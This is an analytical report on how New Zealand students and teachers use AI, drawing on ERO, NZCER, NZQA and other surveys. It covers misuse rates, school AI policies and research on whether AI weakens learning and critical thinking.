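The Wenzhou scale is partly open to the same objection, although Wang and colleagues say plainly that frequent use alone is not a problem. Two of their eight statements are about spending more time on AI. A student who first tried a chatbot in January and was using it for homework by March could truthfully give both a 4. If she then gave the other six a 2, on the disagreeing side of the scale, her total would be

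4 + 4 + (6 × 2) = 20,

which is just short of the 20.5 that the researchers found best marks off the high-scoring group. They had also dropped two of their original ten statements for statistical reasons. One of those was about continuing to use AI despite trouble with other people, which is close to WHO's third criterion.

Some people do report more than heavy use, which counts against the critics' view. According to Dagnino and colleagues, several of the studies they reviewed found signs of tolerance (needing more to get the same satisfaction), withdrawal and compulsive use. One study linked compulsive use of ChatGPT to burnout, anxiety and disturbed sleep. Some of this evidence concerns companion chatbots, so it is more relevant to the parents' worry about attachment than to homework.

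Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different people. A small group of students may well have a serious problem, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it because most users don't have it. But a scale can't establish how large that group is until someone checks the scores against actual impairment, for instance by interviewing high scorers, or by following them for a year as WHO's criteria would suggest. Dagnino and colleagues' own test is whether use brings impairment, loss of control or distress, which seems right.

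### Students who say they would rather not use it

In several recent American surveys, students use AI while saying it is bad for them, which can look like addiction. Fizz, a social media platform for students, surveyed 5,282 college students for *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026) and reported that 56 percent would permanently ban AI. Two in three of the heaviest users said school would become much harder without it.

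Fizz's figures don't really support its headline. Only one in five of the students who use AI several times a day would ban it, so the heaviest users are much less keen on a ban than students in general. A student may also want a ban without wanting to quit alone and compete with classmates who still have AI. Fizz's respondents may not be typical of students either.

Fizz has better evidence of lost confidence. Daily users were three times as likely as non-users to question their intelligence, and 39 percent of the heaviest users turned to AI when stressed, anxious or alone. But students who already doubted themselves may have been quicker to start using AI daily, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the doubt.

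*Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) used more careful sampling and found a similar mixture of use and unease. It surveyed American undergraduates, including a weighted national sample that Dartmouth (2026) puts at 1,003 students. The students used AI extensively, yet 92 percent agreed that it is harmful to writing. This resembles continuing despite harm, but if that were enough to diagnose addiction, nearly every student who uses AI would qualify. The students also found AI useful for explaining concepts and making practice quizzes, so many may have decided that the benefits outweigh the harm. They reported much more misuse by their peers than by themselves, so some were probably thinking of other people's writing when they agreed that AI is harmful.

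In New Zealand, 48 percent of students feared that relying on AI was eroding their critical thinking and communication skills, according to Studiosity's *2026 New Zealand Student Wellbeing Report* (2026). Studiosity sells study support, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Pressure to use AI explains these answers at least as well as craving does. In an April 2026 Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey of Generation Z (born roughly from the late 1990s to the early 2010s), eight in ten said that relying on AI to finish tasks faster would probably make learning harder in future, according to MeriTalk SLG. An interviewee discussing the survey in Education Week (2026) said that anger and anxiety were now the most common feelings about AI, and that young people were not using it more often than before, even though schools and workplaces increasingly encouraged it. The interviewee's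 explanation was that students feel they have to know AI for their education and future work, whether they like it or not.

The headline of Hale (2026), *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'*, makes a more alarming comparison, but it also describes students who feel pressured to use AI. A student who feels that pressure might stop quite easily if her whole class had to stop too. Nobody has reported having a whole class stop and then asking the students how they got on, although this would be a simple way to find out how many of them can't stop.

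## How much do students use AI, and how much of it breaks the rules?

About three in four New Zealand students use AI for schoolwork, according to ERO. Only 26 percent of primary students and 18 percent of secondary students said they don't use it at all. Twenty-six percent of students said they had used AI for everyday learning in ways they know they shouldn't, and 14 percent said the same about assessments or tests. ERO's key findings give much higher figures for assessments, but these are almost certainly a mistake.

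The three-in-four figure includes everyone who uses AI for schoolwork, however rarely. Some secondary students told ERO that they use it regularly for many tasks, while others use it only occasionally, such as when they are short of time.

### What students use it for

For learning, 65 percent of all students use AI to find information, 57 percent to generate ideas, 53 percent to check their work and 34 percent to produce written content. For assessments, 52 percent use it to find information, 44 percent to generate ideas, 43 percent to check their work and 25 percent to write essays.

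| Use of AI (percent of students) | Learning: primary | Learning: secondary | Assessments: primary | Assessments: secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 62 | 72 | 51 | 53 |
| Generating ideas | 54 | 63 | 44 | 45 |
| Checking work | 45 | 66 | 38 | 52 |
| Solving problems | 39 | 50 | 33 | 34 |
| Summarising documents | 30 | 50 | 24 | 37 |
| Writing paragraphs or essays | 30 | 41 | 24 | 28 |

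Finding information is the most common use of AI and the hardest to interpret, because search engines now include AI and some of these students may only have looked something up. One primary student told ERO that using AI is "basically like google". Students are less likely to have AI write a paragraph by accident, so the figures for writing better show how many students give AI work that they might have learned from.

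Primary and secondary students both use AI less for assessments than for learning, but the difference is roughly twice as large among secondary students. For example, the share using it for writing is 13 percentage points lower for assessments in secondary schools and 6 points lower in primary schools. Students and teachers suggested to ERO that assessment rules and classroom norms limit AI use. That seems likely, since many secondary assessments count towards a qualification, but those stakes could also make older students less willing to admit using AI.

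A quarter of students use AI to write essays for assessments, but they are not necessarily all cheating. The figure could include students who asked for help with an opening sentence as well as those who handed in a complete AI draft. ERO heard that students more often use AI to get started on assessed work than to finish it.

Some students avoid AI because using it feels like cheating, and others use it without much enthusiasm. 55 percent of primary and 66 percent of secondary students said they like using AI for schoolwork, so at least 19 percent of primary and 16 percent of secondary students use it but didn't say they like it.

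### What parents and teachers see

Only 14 percent of primary parents and whānau and 36 percent of secondary parents believe their child uses AI for schoolwork. Another 39 percent of primary parents and 27 percent of secondary parents were unsure. Even among parents of students in Year 11 and above, fewer than half (45 percent) believe their child uses it.

Even if every unsure parent had a child who used AI, the totals would be 53 percent in primary schools and 63 percent in secondary schools, about 20 points below what students reported. If the two samples cover similar families, roughly one parent in five must have wrongly believed that their child did not use AI.

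Part of that gap may arise because parents and children count different things as AI. A parent may think only of ChatGPT, while a child may also count a search engine or an activity the teacher ran in class. But ERO's parent survey was voluntary, and parents who choose to answer questions about AI are probably more alert to it than most.

Primary teachers also report much less AI use than their students do. Only about 10 to 12 percent of teachers said their students use AI to generate ideas, written content or creative work, but 54 percent of primary students said they use it for ideas, 30 percent for written content and 50 percent for creative work. In an average class of 25, 13 or 14 students would use AI for ideas, so nearly every teacher should have been able to report that use.

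In secondary schools, 51 percent of teachers said their students use AI to generate ideas and written content. ERO considers this broadly in line with what students reported, which was 63 percent for ideas and 41 percent for written content. But at those rates, almost every secondary teacher must have some students who do both, so either about half of teachers don't see it or students do it mostly in other subjects. Students did tell ERO that they use AI more in subjects with a lot of writing, such as English.

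The New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER) made a more direct comparison around the end of 2024 by surveying some teachers along with their own classes. One Canterbury teacher, who used AI every week, estimated that less than a third of the class used it at school to support their learning, but 61 percent of the students said they used AI tools at school. This suggests that even a teacher who knows the tools well can miss a lot of student use, though it was a single class of about two dozen, and some students may have been thinking of making pictures for fun.

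Younger students also have a reason not to disclose their AI use. Many AI tools require users to be at least 13 or have adult supervision, and school leaders told ERO that some intermediate students use them anyway.

### Two sets of misuse figures

In Finding 11 and its press release, ERO gives one in five primary and two in five secondary students as the figures for assessments. In the body of the report, those are the figures for everyday learning:

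| Students who say they have knowingly misused AI (percent) | Primary | Secondary | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| For assessments or tests | 11 | 19 | 14 |
| For everyday learning | 19 | 38 | 26 |

There are several reasons to trust the body. ERO discusses assessments and learning separately there, and says that misuse is more common in learning, which would be false if Finding 11 were correct. The totals also fit. With 64 percent of the student sample in primary school, the assessment figures give

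0.64 × 11 + 0.36 × 19 ≈ 14,

which is the total ERO reports for assessments. If Finding 11 were correct, that total would be about 26.

ERO's summary report contains the contradiction on a single page. The heading repeats Finding 11, but the first bullet point under it gives 19 percent for secondary students and 11 percent for primary students. Under Finding 12, the report gives 38 percent for secondary students and 19 percent for primary students for schoolwork. Because 19 appears in both pairs, someone could easily have copied the wrong pair into the heading.

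ERO had not corrected the opening of its web page for the report by late August 2026. The mistake matters because it doubles the reported share of secondary students who admit to misusing AI in assessments, some of which count towards NCEA. The correct figures for assessments are 11 and 19 percent.

### What the misuse figures leave out

ERO asked students whether they had knowingly misused AI, but students can also break a rule without knowing it. Fourteen percent of students were unsure whether they had used AI inappropriately for assessments or tests, though ERO's summary applies this figure to schoolwork in general. The share was 17 percent in primary schools and 9 percent in secondary schools.

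Adding these to the students who admitted misuse gives 28 percent at both primary and secondary level. The other 72 percent at each level say they have never misused AI in an assessment. Secondary students admit to more misuse, perhaps partly because they know the rules better.

At least 24 percent of students use AI to find information for assessments and believe they have never misused it, since 52 percent use it this way and only 28 percent admitted misuse or were unsure. Many of them are probably right, because NCEA rules allow AI in some internal assessments, and a student may have used a chatbot to revise beforehand. But ERO says that schools generally don't permit AI in assessments or tests, so others may be breaking rules without realising it.

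Students may also hide misuse they know about. NZCER tested for this with a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without anyone knowing who did. The researchers gave one randomly chosen group a list of harmless statements and asked only how many applied to them. Another group received the same list plus a statement about using AI for schoolwork "in ways my school might not like". The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share of students to whom the extra statement applies.

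Only one school, an Auckland intermediate with 58 responses, had enough to analyse. The difference was 0.99, which taken literally means that 99 percent of the students used AI in ways the school might not like. Allowing for chance, NZCER puts the true difference above 0.39, or 39 percent of students. Even 39 percent is about twice the 19 percent of primary students who told ERO they had knowingly misused AI for learning.

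The estimate of 99 percent can't be right if the students answered the other questions honestly, because 40 percent of those at the same school said they never use AI. Guessing is another problem, and some children probably did guess. If every student had picked a number at random between zero and the length of the list, adding one statement would have raised the average by 0.5, which is more than the lower limit of 0.39. The extra statement is also milder than ERO's question, since a school "might not like" something it hasn't forbidden.

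NZCER treats the result as speculative, which seems right. The result gives some reason to suspect, as ERO does, that students under-report misuse when asked directly, but it can't show by how much.

### Why students do it, and who gets caught

Students told ERO they misused AI in assessments mostly because of tight deadlines, too much work, and wanting better grades. In everyday learning, secondary students also used it when a task felt repetitive or when they thought they already understood the material. Primary students were more often experimenting, for example by making images when they were supposed to be working. ERO doesn't say how many students gave each reason.

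A student who uses AI to skip practice she doesn't need loses little, but she may misjudge what she needs. Teachers also told ERO that some primary students had used AI during e-asTTle, a test that teachers use to find out what their students can do. A student who does this gains no qualification, and her teacher may then give her work that is too hard.

Most students, 83 percent, said a teacher had never caught them misusing AI. This isn't a detection rate, because it includes all the students who had done nothing wrong. The secondary figures allow a better estimate. Teachers had caught 6 percent of secondary students, while 38 percent admitted to misuse in learning alone. At most, then, teachers had caught

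6 / 38 ≈ 16 percent

of those who admitted it, or about one in six. The chance of being caught on any single occasion would be lower still, because many of these students have presumably done it more than once.

Yet 62 percent of secondary students think a student who misused AI would likely be caught. Students told ERO that they are more careful when they expect a teacher to notice. Much of the deterrence in schools may therefore come from students overestimating the chance of being caught.

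In secondary schools, 77 percent of teachers had encountered AI misuse, compared with 27 percent in primary schools. ERO's percentages imply that about four in ten secondary teachers encounter it frequently or very frequently, compared with 4 percent of primary teachers. ERO contrasts the teachers' reports with the small number of students who say they have been caught, and suggests that some misuse goes unnoticed. That is probably true, but the contrast is weak evidence for it, because a secondary teacher may teach 100 students or more and needs to catch only one to have encountered misuse.

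Teachers also told ERO that stronger students hide their use of AI better. This is plausible because a polished paragraph stands out more when it comes from a student who usually struggles to write one. If teachers detect AI this way, they will catch weaker students more often even if weaker and stronger students break the rules equally often.

ERO's summary puts this more firmly than its full report. The summary says that students with stronger literacy and digital skills themselves report these more sophisticated uses, and that this "is creating an equity gap". The full report describes a risk and relies on interviews. Teachers can't easily know how often they miss misuse. If a teacher rarely catches her best students, they may be hiding it well or not doing it. To tell which, ERO would need to compare how often strong and weak students admit to misuse with how often teachers catch them,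 and it doesn't report that comparison.

### What had changed since 2024

RNZ's *Dire need for AI support in primary, intermediate schools survey shows* (2025) covered the NZCER survey in August, but the research dates from around the end of 2024, more than a year before ERO's. NZCER's students and ERO's primary students were all in Years 5 to 8. NZCER's students came from four schools, and NZCER reported each school separately because combining the results might mislead.

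| Students in Years 5 to 8 (percent) | NZCER, late 2024: lowest and highest school | ERO, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 52 to 91 | 74 |
| Generate ideas | 6 to 32 | 54 |
| Check or fix writing | 29 to 45 | 45 (check work), 48 (spelling and grammar) |
| Write stories or poems (NZCER), written content (ERO) | 9 to 29 | 30 |
| Make pictures (NZCER), images or music (ERO) | 24 to 68 | 50 |

The first row doesn't show that use had grown, because ERO's 74 percent is higher than the figures for three of NZCER's schools and lower than the figure for the fourth. NZCER also counted any use of AI, including games and chatting, while ERO counted only use for schoolwork.

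The figures for generating ideas are much stronger evidence. NZCER reported its percentages for particular tasks as shares of the students who used AI, while ERO reported shares of all students. In ERO's figures, 54 percent of students used AI to generate ideas and 74 percent used AI at all, so about 73 percent of AI users generated ideas with it, compared with no more than 32 percent at any of NZCER's schools. However, NZCER's question was narrower, covering only ideas for school projects or homework.

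If anything, the way NZCER recruited students should have made the earlier figures too high. Teachers volunteered their classes, and 65 percent of those who answered a question about their interest in AI said they were more interested than their colleagues. Most of the students were in Years 7 and 8, the older half of the range. More students in these years were therefore probably using AI to come up with ideas by 2026, though four schools are too few to estimate the increase.

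Only 14 to 21 percent of students in NZCER's study used AI at least once a week. Between 55 and 72 percent at each school agreed that using AI for learning sometimes feels like cheating. Some primary students similarly told ERO in 2026 that misusing it "wouldn't feel right". Most students in NZCER's study also agreed that it is important to follow the rules on AI, but at three of the four schools, no more than one in five could remember an adult at school talking to them about when it was all right to use it.

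## How do teachers use AI, and what rules have schools set?

Teachers in New Zealand are at least as likely to use AI as their students. In ERO's survey, 88 percent of primary teachers used it for their work, compared with 74 percent of primary students. The figure was 82 percent for both secondary teachers and secondary students, and 93 percent for school leaders. Yet for every kind of AI policy ERO asked about, most leaders said their school didn't have a finished one.

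### What staff use it for

Teachers mostly use AI to prepare lessons. Of those who use it, 79 percent use it to tailor teaching resources, for example by rewriting a text for weaker readers, and 65 percent use it to plan lessons. Fewer use it to design assessments (44 percent), write reports to parents (31 percent) or mark work and give feedback (22 percent). They seem to use AI most for tasks where they can fix its mistakes before a student sees them.

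Leaders mainly use AI to draft messages (80 percent) and summarise information (70 percent). More leaders use it to help write school policies and guidance (47 percent) than work in a school with a policy on students' use of AI for learning (31 percent).

Teachers' use of AI doesn't vary with how long they have taught. Those who avoid AI often said it was unreliable, put privacy at risk or took too long to learn to use well. ERO also heard from a small group of "conscientious objectors", who worried about the example that using AI would set for students.

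Although 73 percent of teachers said they were quite or very confident using AI, 45 percent said they didn't know enough to use the tools properly. If the same teachers answered both questions, at least 18 percent gave both answers (73 + 45 − 100 = 18). These teachers may be comfortable making a worksheet with AI but unsure about using it for riskier tasks. ERO heard that confidence was strongest for planning and weaker for assessment.

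### Does AI save teachers time?

More than half of teachers said AI makes their job easier, and very few said it makes it harder. The balance is much better in primary schools:

| Teachers' answers (percent) | Primary | Secondary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes the job easier | 65 | 46 | 55 |
| AI makes the job harder | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Less time tailoring resources | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Less time planning lessons | 59 | 44 | 52 |
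| More time checking that work is the student's own | under 10 | 56 | not given |

56 percent of secondary teachers spend more time checking students' work, but only 13 percent find the job harder. At least 43 percent therefore do more checking without finding the job harder overall. Either the time they save on preparation makes up for it, or the checking doesn't take long. ERO asked whether time had gone up or down, but the main report doesn't include hours, so a teacher who saves three hours on planning and loses one to checking would give the same answers as a teacher who saves one and loses three.

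Teachers save time by using AI themselves, but they have to check students' work because students use it too. A secondary teacher who stopped using AI would lose the time savings and still have to do the checking.

ERO reports that secondary teachers who had seen misuse were 5.5 times more likely than others to spend extra time on checks. If that is a simple ratio, about 69 percent of teachers who had seen misuse spent extra time, against 13 percent of the rest. But regression models of yes-or-no answers usually produce odds ratios, and an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean roughly 65 percent against 25. It is also unclear whether seeing misuse led teachers to check more, because teachers who check more carefully will find more misuse.

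Leaders were much more positive than teachers, and 90 percent of them believed that AI makes teachers' jobs easier. Both groups could be right, since leaders were judging the staff as a whole and each teacher was judging her own job. But leaders may also see less of the work of checking what AI produces. One primary teacher described generating worksheets that didn't match the New Zealand curriculum and needed "a lot of editing".

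### National rules and advice

The Ministry of Education gives schools advice, NZQA sets binding assessment rules, and the Teaching Council, which registers teachers, sets professional standards. The Ministry also encourages each school to add its own rules.

The Ministry of Education's *Generative AI* page is mostly advisory. It suggests that staff check what AI tools produce, keep personal data out of them, and expect them to be weak on Māori and Pacific languages and knowledge. It also suggests seven headings for a school policy, including privacy, staff training and review, but schools have to decide what goes under them. Its instruction never to send an AI tool the personal information of anyone under 13 is much firmer.

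Cunningham (2025), in *Educators concerned as Govt u-turns on AI*, reported that the Ministry had dropped its earlier opposition to AI marking and now accepted that AI could help teachers mark more efficiently. It still discouraged using AI for complex content, internal NCEA assessments and summative marking, which sums up what a student has achieved. Principals and other educators complained that this left too much up to them. Two months earlier, Claire Amos of the Auckland Secondary Principals' Association had made a similar complaint to RNZ (2025), saying that the guidance was very high-level and no substitute for central training.

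NZQA's *Assessment and Examination for NCEA and New Zealand Scholarship Rules 2026* are secondary legislation, so they have legal force. They apply from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2027. Under the rules, a student plagiarises if she presents machine-generated content as her own work without fully acknowledging it.

Acknowledging AI is therefore necessary, but it isn't enough to earn credit. A student who states that a chatbot wrote her whole essay hasn't plagiarised under this definition, but the essay doesn't show what she can do. The Ministry of Education treats an assessment as invalid if AI produced the evidence that a teacher assesses as the student's. It suggests judging whether work is a student's own by asking whether she could repeat it in a different context.

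The ban on AI in external assessment covers paraphrasing tools and any other tool that generates content automatically, according to NZQA's *Guidance on the acceptable use of Artificial Intelligence*. For internal assessment, the rules vary by standard. RNZ's *Artificial intelligence exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) reported that 80 percent of the previous year's NCEA credits came from internal assessment, so the outright ban covers only about a fifth of them. The Ministry has since updated the conditions for every internal assessment to give clearer guidance on authenticity, according to NZQA's *Leading National Assessment Seminar 2026* (2026), a handbook for senior school staff.

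NZQA suggests that teachers verify authorship by checking in regularly while students work, asking follow-up questions, and comparing the work with the student's earlier writing. It also lists signs of AI use, such as American spelling and too many commas, which seem like weak evidence. It tells teachers not to rely on AI detectors alone, because detectors can wrongly flag honest students' work.

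A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 10 students in 100 misuse AI in an assessment, and that a detector catches 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of honest work. It would flag 8 students who had misused AI and, on average, 4.5 who had not:

4.5 / (8 + 4.5) = 36 percent.

More than a third of the accusations would be false, even though the detector makes a mistake on only one honest essay in twenty.

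The Teaching Council's 2026 standards apply to teachers at every level. According to ERO, teachers who use AI are expected to do so safely, ethically and in ways that support learning, but no teacher has to use it. From 2027 the standards will form part of appraisals and the renewal of practising certificates, which gives teachers a professional reason to take AI seriously. Like the Ministry's advice, the standards don't specify whether a particular Year 10 class may use a chatbot for a given essay.

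### How schools fill in the detail

Some schools mostly repeat the national advice. Hagley College's *26 NCEA Booklet* (2026) restates NZQA's ban on AI in external assessment and tells students to check facts, avoid entering personal data, watch for cultural bias and follow school policy. Mount Aspiring College's *Guidelines for the use of Artificial Intelligence at MAC* (2026) add that the school may monitor AI use on its network, that staff and students should report misuse to senior leaders, and that the school will review the policy every year.

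Individual departments may also write rules. *Guidance for Teachers and HODs in Aotearoa PE Contexts* (2025), from the physical education teachers' association PENZ, says a school-wide policy is best but a departmental one still helps. A departmental policy is sensible when the school has none, though a student could then face different rules in physical education and history.

The figures from ERO's survey show how many schools had got as far as a finished policy:

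| Leaders reporting a policy on (percent) | Primary | Secondary | All | All, still being written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' use of AI for teaching | 24 | 41 | 28 | 41 |
| Teachers' use of AI for assessment | 17 | 41 | 23 | 40 |
| Privacy and data security | 24 | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| Students' use of AI for learning | 26 | 46 | 31 | 33 |
| Students' use of AI for assessment | 22 | 77 | 36 | 24 |

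An authenticity policy covering AI is the only AI policy that most secondary schools have. NZQA requires one from schools that assess for NCEA, yet 21 percent of secondary leaders said theirs was still in development. Some of these leaders may not have counted an older authenticity policy that mentioned AI.

These figures are best taken from the body text of ERO's full report. One heading in that report says that around one in five leaders don't have a policy on teachers' use of AI for assessment, but the text below it says that about one in five do. ERO's summary report gives 26 percent for students' use in learning, which is the figure for primary schools, not the total.

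Leaders in large schools were also more likely to report a policy on using AI for teaching (34 percent, compared with 15 percent in small schools). The Ministry leaves the details to each school, and a principal who also teaches a class has less time to write policies.

### Unread guidance and unclear rules

In ERO's survey, 53 percent of leaders and 73 percent of teachers had not looked at the Ministry's guidance, which schools are supposed to build on, and 48 percent of teachers didn't know it existed. The Ministry updated the guidance in the same term as the survey, so few people would have had long to read the new version, but a version had been available since 2023.

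Of the teachers who had seen it, 64 percent found it useful. As a share of all teachers, that is

0.27 × 64 ≈ 17 percent,

or about one in six. NZQA's guidance did better, but 55 percent of secondary teachers hadn't looked at that either, and nor had 25 percent of secondary leaders. Writing better guidance would help only if teachers also read it.

A finished school policy on AI isn't always useful. In secondary schools, 59 percent of teachers found their school's policy on using AI for learning useful, compared with 48 percent of students. In primary schools that had such a policy, 68 percent of teachers weren't sure whether it was useful. The NZCER study of four primary schools found that most pupils were unsure of their school's rules.

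Secondary students told ERO that teachers apply the same policy differently. One teacher encourages AI for a task, another forbids it, and a third wants students to ask first. About a quarter of leaders, and 36 percent of those in secondary schools, said individual teachers make the rules. Some variation makes sense, because using a chatbot to explain a chemistry diagram is different from using it to draft an English essay. But students need to know which rule applies before they start.

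### "Strategic" and "unplanned" schools

ERO classifies around three in four schools as having an "unplanned" approach to AI and the rest as having a planned or "strategic" one. The main report doesn't give the criteria for the two groups or show how the share was calculated.

The "three in four" figure is close to the share of leaders without a finished policy, which was 64 to 77 percent, depending on the policy. If ERO used those answers, a school still writing its rules would count as having no plan. For teachers' use of AI in teaching, 72 percent of leaders had no finished policy, but only about 31 percent had no policy and weren't writing one. The "three in four" may therefore include many schools that were planning at the time.

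Whether a school has a written AI policy is an imperfect sign of how well it has planned. A small primary school might think carefully and decide to keep AI out of its classrooms without ever writing a policy, while another school might adopt a template that nobody reads. ERO's description of strategic schools includes staff training and chances to practise as well as rules.

### Two schools and a traffic light

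The primary school that ERO presents as a case study has students from Year 1 to Year 8. It built its approach in stages:

1. Leaders surveyed the staff, and surveyed and interviewed students in Years 7 and 8, about how they already used AI.
2. An associate principal became the school's "AI champion" and took a sabbatical in 2024 to study the subject.
3. At the start of 2025, teachers had training from the champion and an outside IT provider, followed by time to experiment. One used AI to help organise the swimming programme.
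4. The school wrote a policy for staff and students. The champion or the principal must approve each tool, and nobody may enter information that identifies a person.
5. Teachers taught students how to write prompts and judge the answers, and used screen-monitoring software to watch for misuse.

Students in Years 1 to 4 may not use AI, and those in Years 5 and 6 may use it very little. Students in Years 7 and 8 may use it with a teacher's permission to brainstorm or outline their writing, but not to do the work for them. If a student breaks the rules, the teacher first talks to the student, then limits their access to devices or AI, and finally contacts their parents if necessary. Even the oldest students are mostly under 13, the minimum age for ChatGPT, so it matters which tools are approved.

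The secondary case study, a girls' school, also began with a survey but put more effort into training. Its AI lead designed a staff course with beginner, intermediate and advanced levels, and new teachers take it when they join. All Year 9 students take four modules on how AI works, what can go wrong and what the school expects. According to ERO's guide for secondary schools, students compare AI answers with other sources, look for errors and consider whose perspectives are missing.

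The school bans AI in assessments unless a teacher explicitly permits it, and students must acknowledge any permitted use. They sign declarations that the work is their own, and teachers may ask for notes and drafts. The school also uses secure assessment software and blocks VPNs, which students could use to get around its network controls. A student who misuses AI may fail the assessment or have to redo it. In class, one teacher asks students who want to use a tool what its educational benefit is, and refuses if they can't answer.

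ERO also describes a much simpler scheme, in which a primary school gives each task a traffic-light colour:

- Red means that students may not use AI.
- Yellow means that they may make limited use of it under a teacher's supervision.
- Green means that the teacher expects them to use it as part of the task.

Under one school's traffic-light scheme for AI use, a teacher might mark a spelling test red, brainstorming for a story yellow, and a lesson on spotting a chatbot's mistakes green. Students helped develop the scheme, and the school shared it with parents. PENZ recommends a traffic-light system too.

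The scheme sets a rule for each task, so students don't have to work out how a general policy applies. Two teachers could still give the same task different colours, but their students would at least know which rule to follow. The scheme can't ensure that students think, because a child can copy an answer during a yellow task as easily as before if the teacher isn't watching.

### Do strategic schools do better?

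ERO says a strategic approach is the "most likely" to make the most of AI while managing its risks. This is partly true by definition, because ERO describes strategic schools as those that provide clear guidance, training and supervised practice, and then credits them with supporting safe and effective use by providing those things. It would be more useful to test whether their students learn more, think better or misuse AI less.

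ERO reports that the primary school's openness makes students less likely to rely on AI to do their work, and that the secondary school's approach makes misuse less likely. The case studies can't test these effects, because ERO chose them as examples of good practice, gives no figures for misuse or learning before and after the changes, and doesn't compare either school's results with those of a school without a planned approach.

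Both schools are also large, urban and in well-off communities, and those advantages could produce good results on their own. A large school can more easily spare a senior teacher for a sabbatical, and children from well-off families may have more help at home with homework and technology. ERO accepts in its summary that the champion model is harder to run in small schools and that any school can come to depend too heavily on one person. Small schools do have one advantage. A leader at one told ERO that teachers there know their students well enough to tell whether they did the work themselves.

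Comparing schools with and without AI policies would not be enough to show what effect the policies have. Secondary schools have far more policies than primary schools, yet their students admit to more misuse and their teachers report more harm to critical thinking. Secondary students are older and more independent, and they face higher stakes, so this pattern doesn't show that policies cause misuse. Differences in wealth could also distort the comparison by making schools with a strategic approach to AI look better than they are.

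There is some evidence that clearer rules reduce confusion. Secondary students were less likely than primary students to be unsure whether they had misused AI in an assessment, and their schools are much more likely to have a policy on AI. Age may explain some of that gap, but students at the traffic-light school also said explicit expectations were easier to follow. A small school could copy the coloured posters and the rule against entering students' names at almost no cost.

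Grades would be a poor way to settle the larger question. One secondary leader worried that the school's students were "getting a tougher road in NCEA" because the school checked their work more strictly than others did. If so, a school that manages AI well could report lower internal grades than one that lets misuse through. A fairer test would compare similar students at both kinds of school on supervised work without AI, before and after the strategic schools adopt their new approach.

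## Do experiments show that AI weakens students' thinking?

In some experiments, students learned less when AI did their practice for them. In others, they learned more when teachers built AI into their lessons, and in some large trials an AI tutor made little difference. Very few researchers have tested critical thinking itself, and none of the trials described here tested whether months of ordinary chatbot use weakens it. The teachers who told ERO that AI does harm could still be right, because psychologists can explain fairly well how it would do so.

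### Why effort builds knowledge

Lodge and Loble (2026) set out that explanation for a network of Australian education leaders in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*. They start with two kinds of memory. Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about, and it can handle only a few new pieces of information at a time, perhaps four. Long-term memory stores what the person has learned, and it has no practical limit.

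A student learns by processing new information in working memory and connecting it to what she already knows. The connected knowledge forms a *schema*, which she can later use as a single piece. A Year 9 student solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 may have to keep track of every step separately. A Year 12 student recognises the kind of equation at once, which leaves most of her working memory free for the physics problem that contains it.

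Schemas take effort to build. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for effort that slows students down at the time but helps them remember later. In a 2025 classroom study by Duplice, which Lodge and Loble cite, students who had to produce vocabulary words from cues remembered more in the long run than students who just reviewed the words.

Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to an outside tool, can remove this effort. Lodge and Loble think offloading helps when it removes work that has little to do with the lesson, such as making sense of a badly laid-out worksheet, because the student then has more working memory for the lesson itself. It does harm when it removes the work she needs to do to build the schema. The same request can therefore be helpful in one lesson and harmful in another. Asking AI to correct the spelling in a history essay does a student little harm,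 but in a spelling lesson it would leave her with nothing to practise.

This theory is mainly about knowledge, so linking it to critical thinking takes a further argument. Lodge and Loble argue, following the psychologist Daniel Willingham, that people mostly think critically by using what they know about a subject. A historian, for example, doubts a document because she knows who wrote it and what they stood to gain. A student who had let a chatbot do her history homework would have less knowledge to draw on.

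But Lodge and Loble accept that some skills carry over between subjects, including parts of logic and the ability to recognise that you are out of your depth. A student could therefore learn less from a particular task and still reason as well as before, so a lower maths score doesn't show that her critical thinking has suffered.

### One essay plan, two ways of using AI

Suppose a Year 11 student has to plan an essay on the causes of the First World War. She asks a chatbot for a plan and in a few seconds gets five headings with evidence under each. She hasn't had to recall the causes, decide which mattered most or put them in order, which are the parts of the task that would have taught her some history. She may not notice what she has missed. Lodge and Loble warn that fluent text creates an "illusion of competence", in which people mistake how easily they can read something for how well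 they know it.

Her classmate writes down three causes from memory and asks the chatbot to question her plan. It asks why she put alliances before nationalism, and whether the war would have started without the assassination in Sarajevo. She has to search her memory and defend her choices, which is probably harder than planning the essay alone. If she instead asks for feedback and the chatbot points out that her second paragraph lacks evidence, she still has to find the evidence.

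Many real requests are harder to classify. Lodge and Loble consider it helpful to brainstorm counter-arguments with AI, but they also list generating ideas among the work that students shouldn't hand over. Generating ideas is most of the work in planning an essay. It probably matters whether the student tries to think of some herself before asking AI, though experiments on this have mixed results. More than half of the students in ERO's survey use AI to generate ideas for learning, but the figure doesn't show how many of them tried first.

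### Three outcomes, and how to read the numbers

Researchers could test these two students in at least three ways, and people often confuse the results:

- **Performance with AI** is how good the essay plan is while the student has the chatbot.
- **Learning** is what she can do later without AI, such as explaining the causes of the war in an exam.
- **Critical thinking** is how well she can weigh evidence or judge an argument on her own, ideally on a topic she hasn't practised.

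AI can improve students' performance while reducing how much they learn, which Lodge and Loble call the "performance paradox". They think studies of AI disagree because the positive ones measure performance and the negative ones measure learning. That is probably true of some studies. But Lodge and Loble count post-tests and exams as measures of performance, even though the best-known evidence of harm also comes from an exam. The paradox can't explain why several trials found gains on tests that students sat without AI.

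Most trials report their effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a test has an average of 60 marks and a standard deviation of 15, about two-thirds of students will typically score between 45 and 75. On that test, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations would be worth

0.26 × 15 ≈ 4 marks,

enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, ahead of 60 percent of the others.

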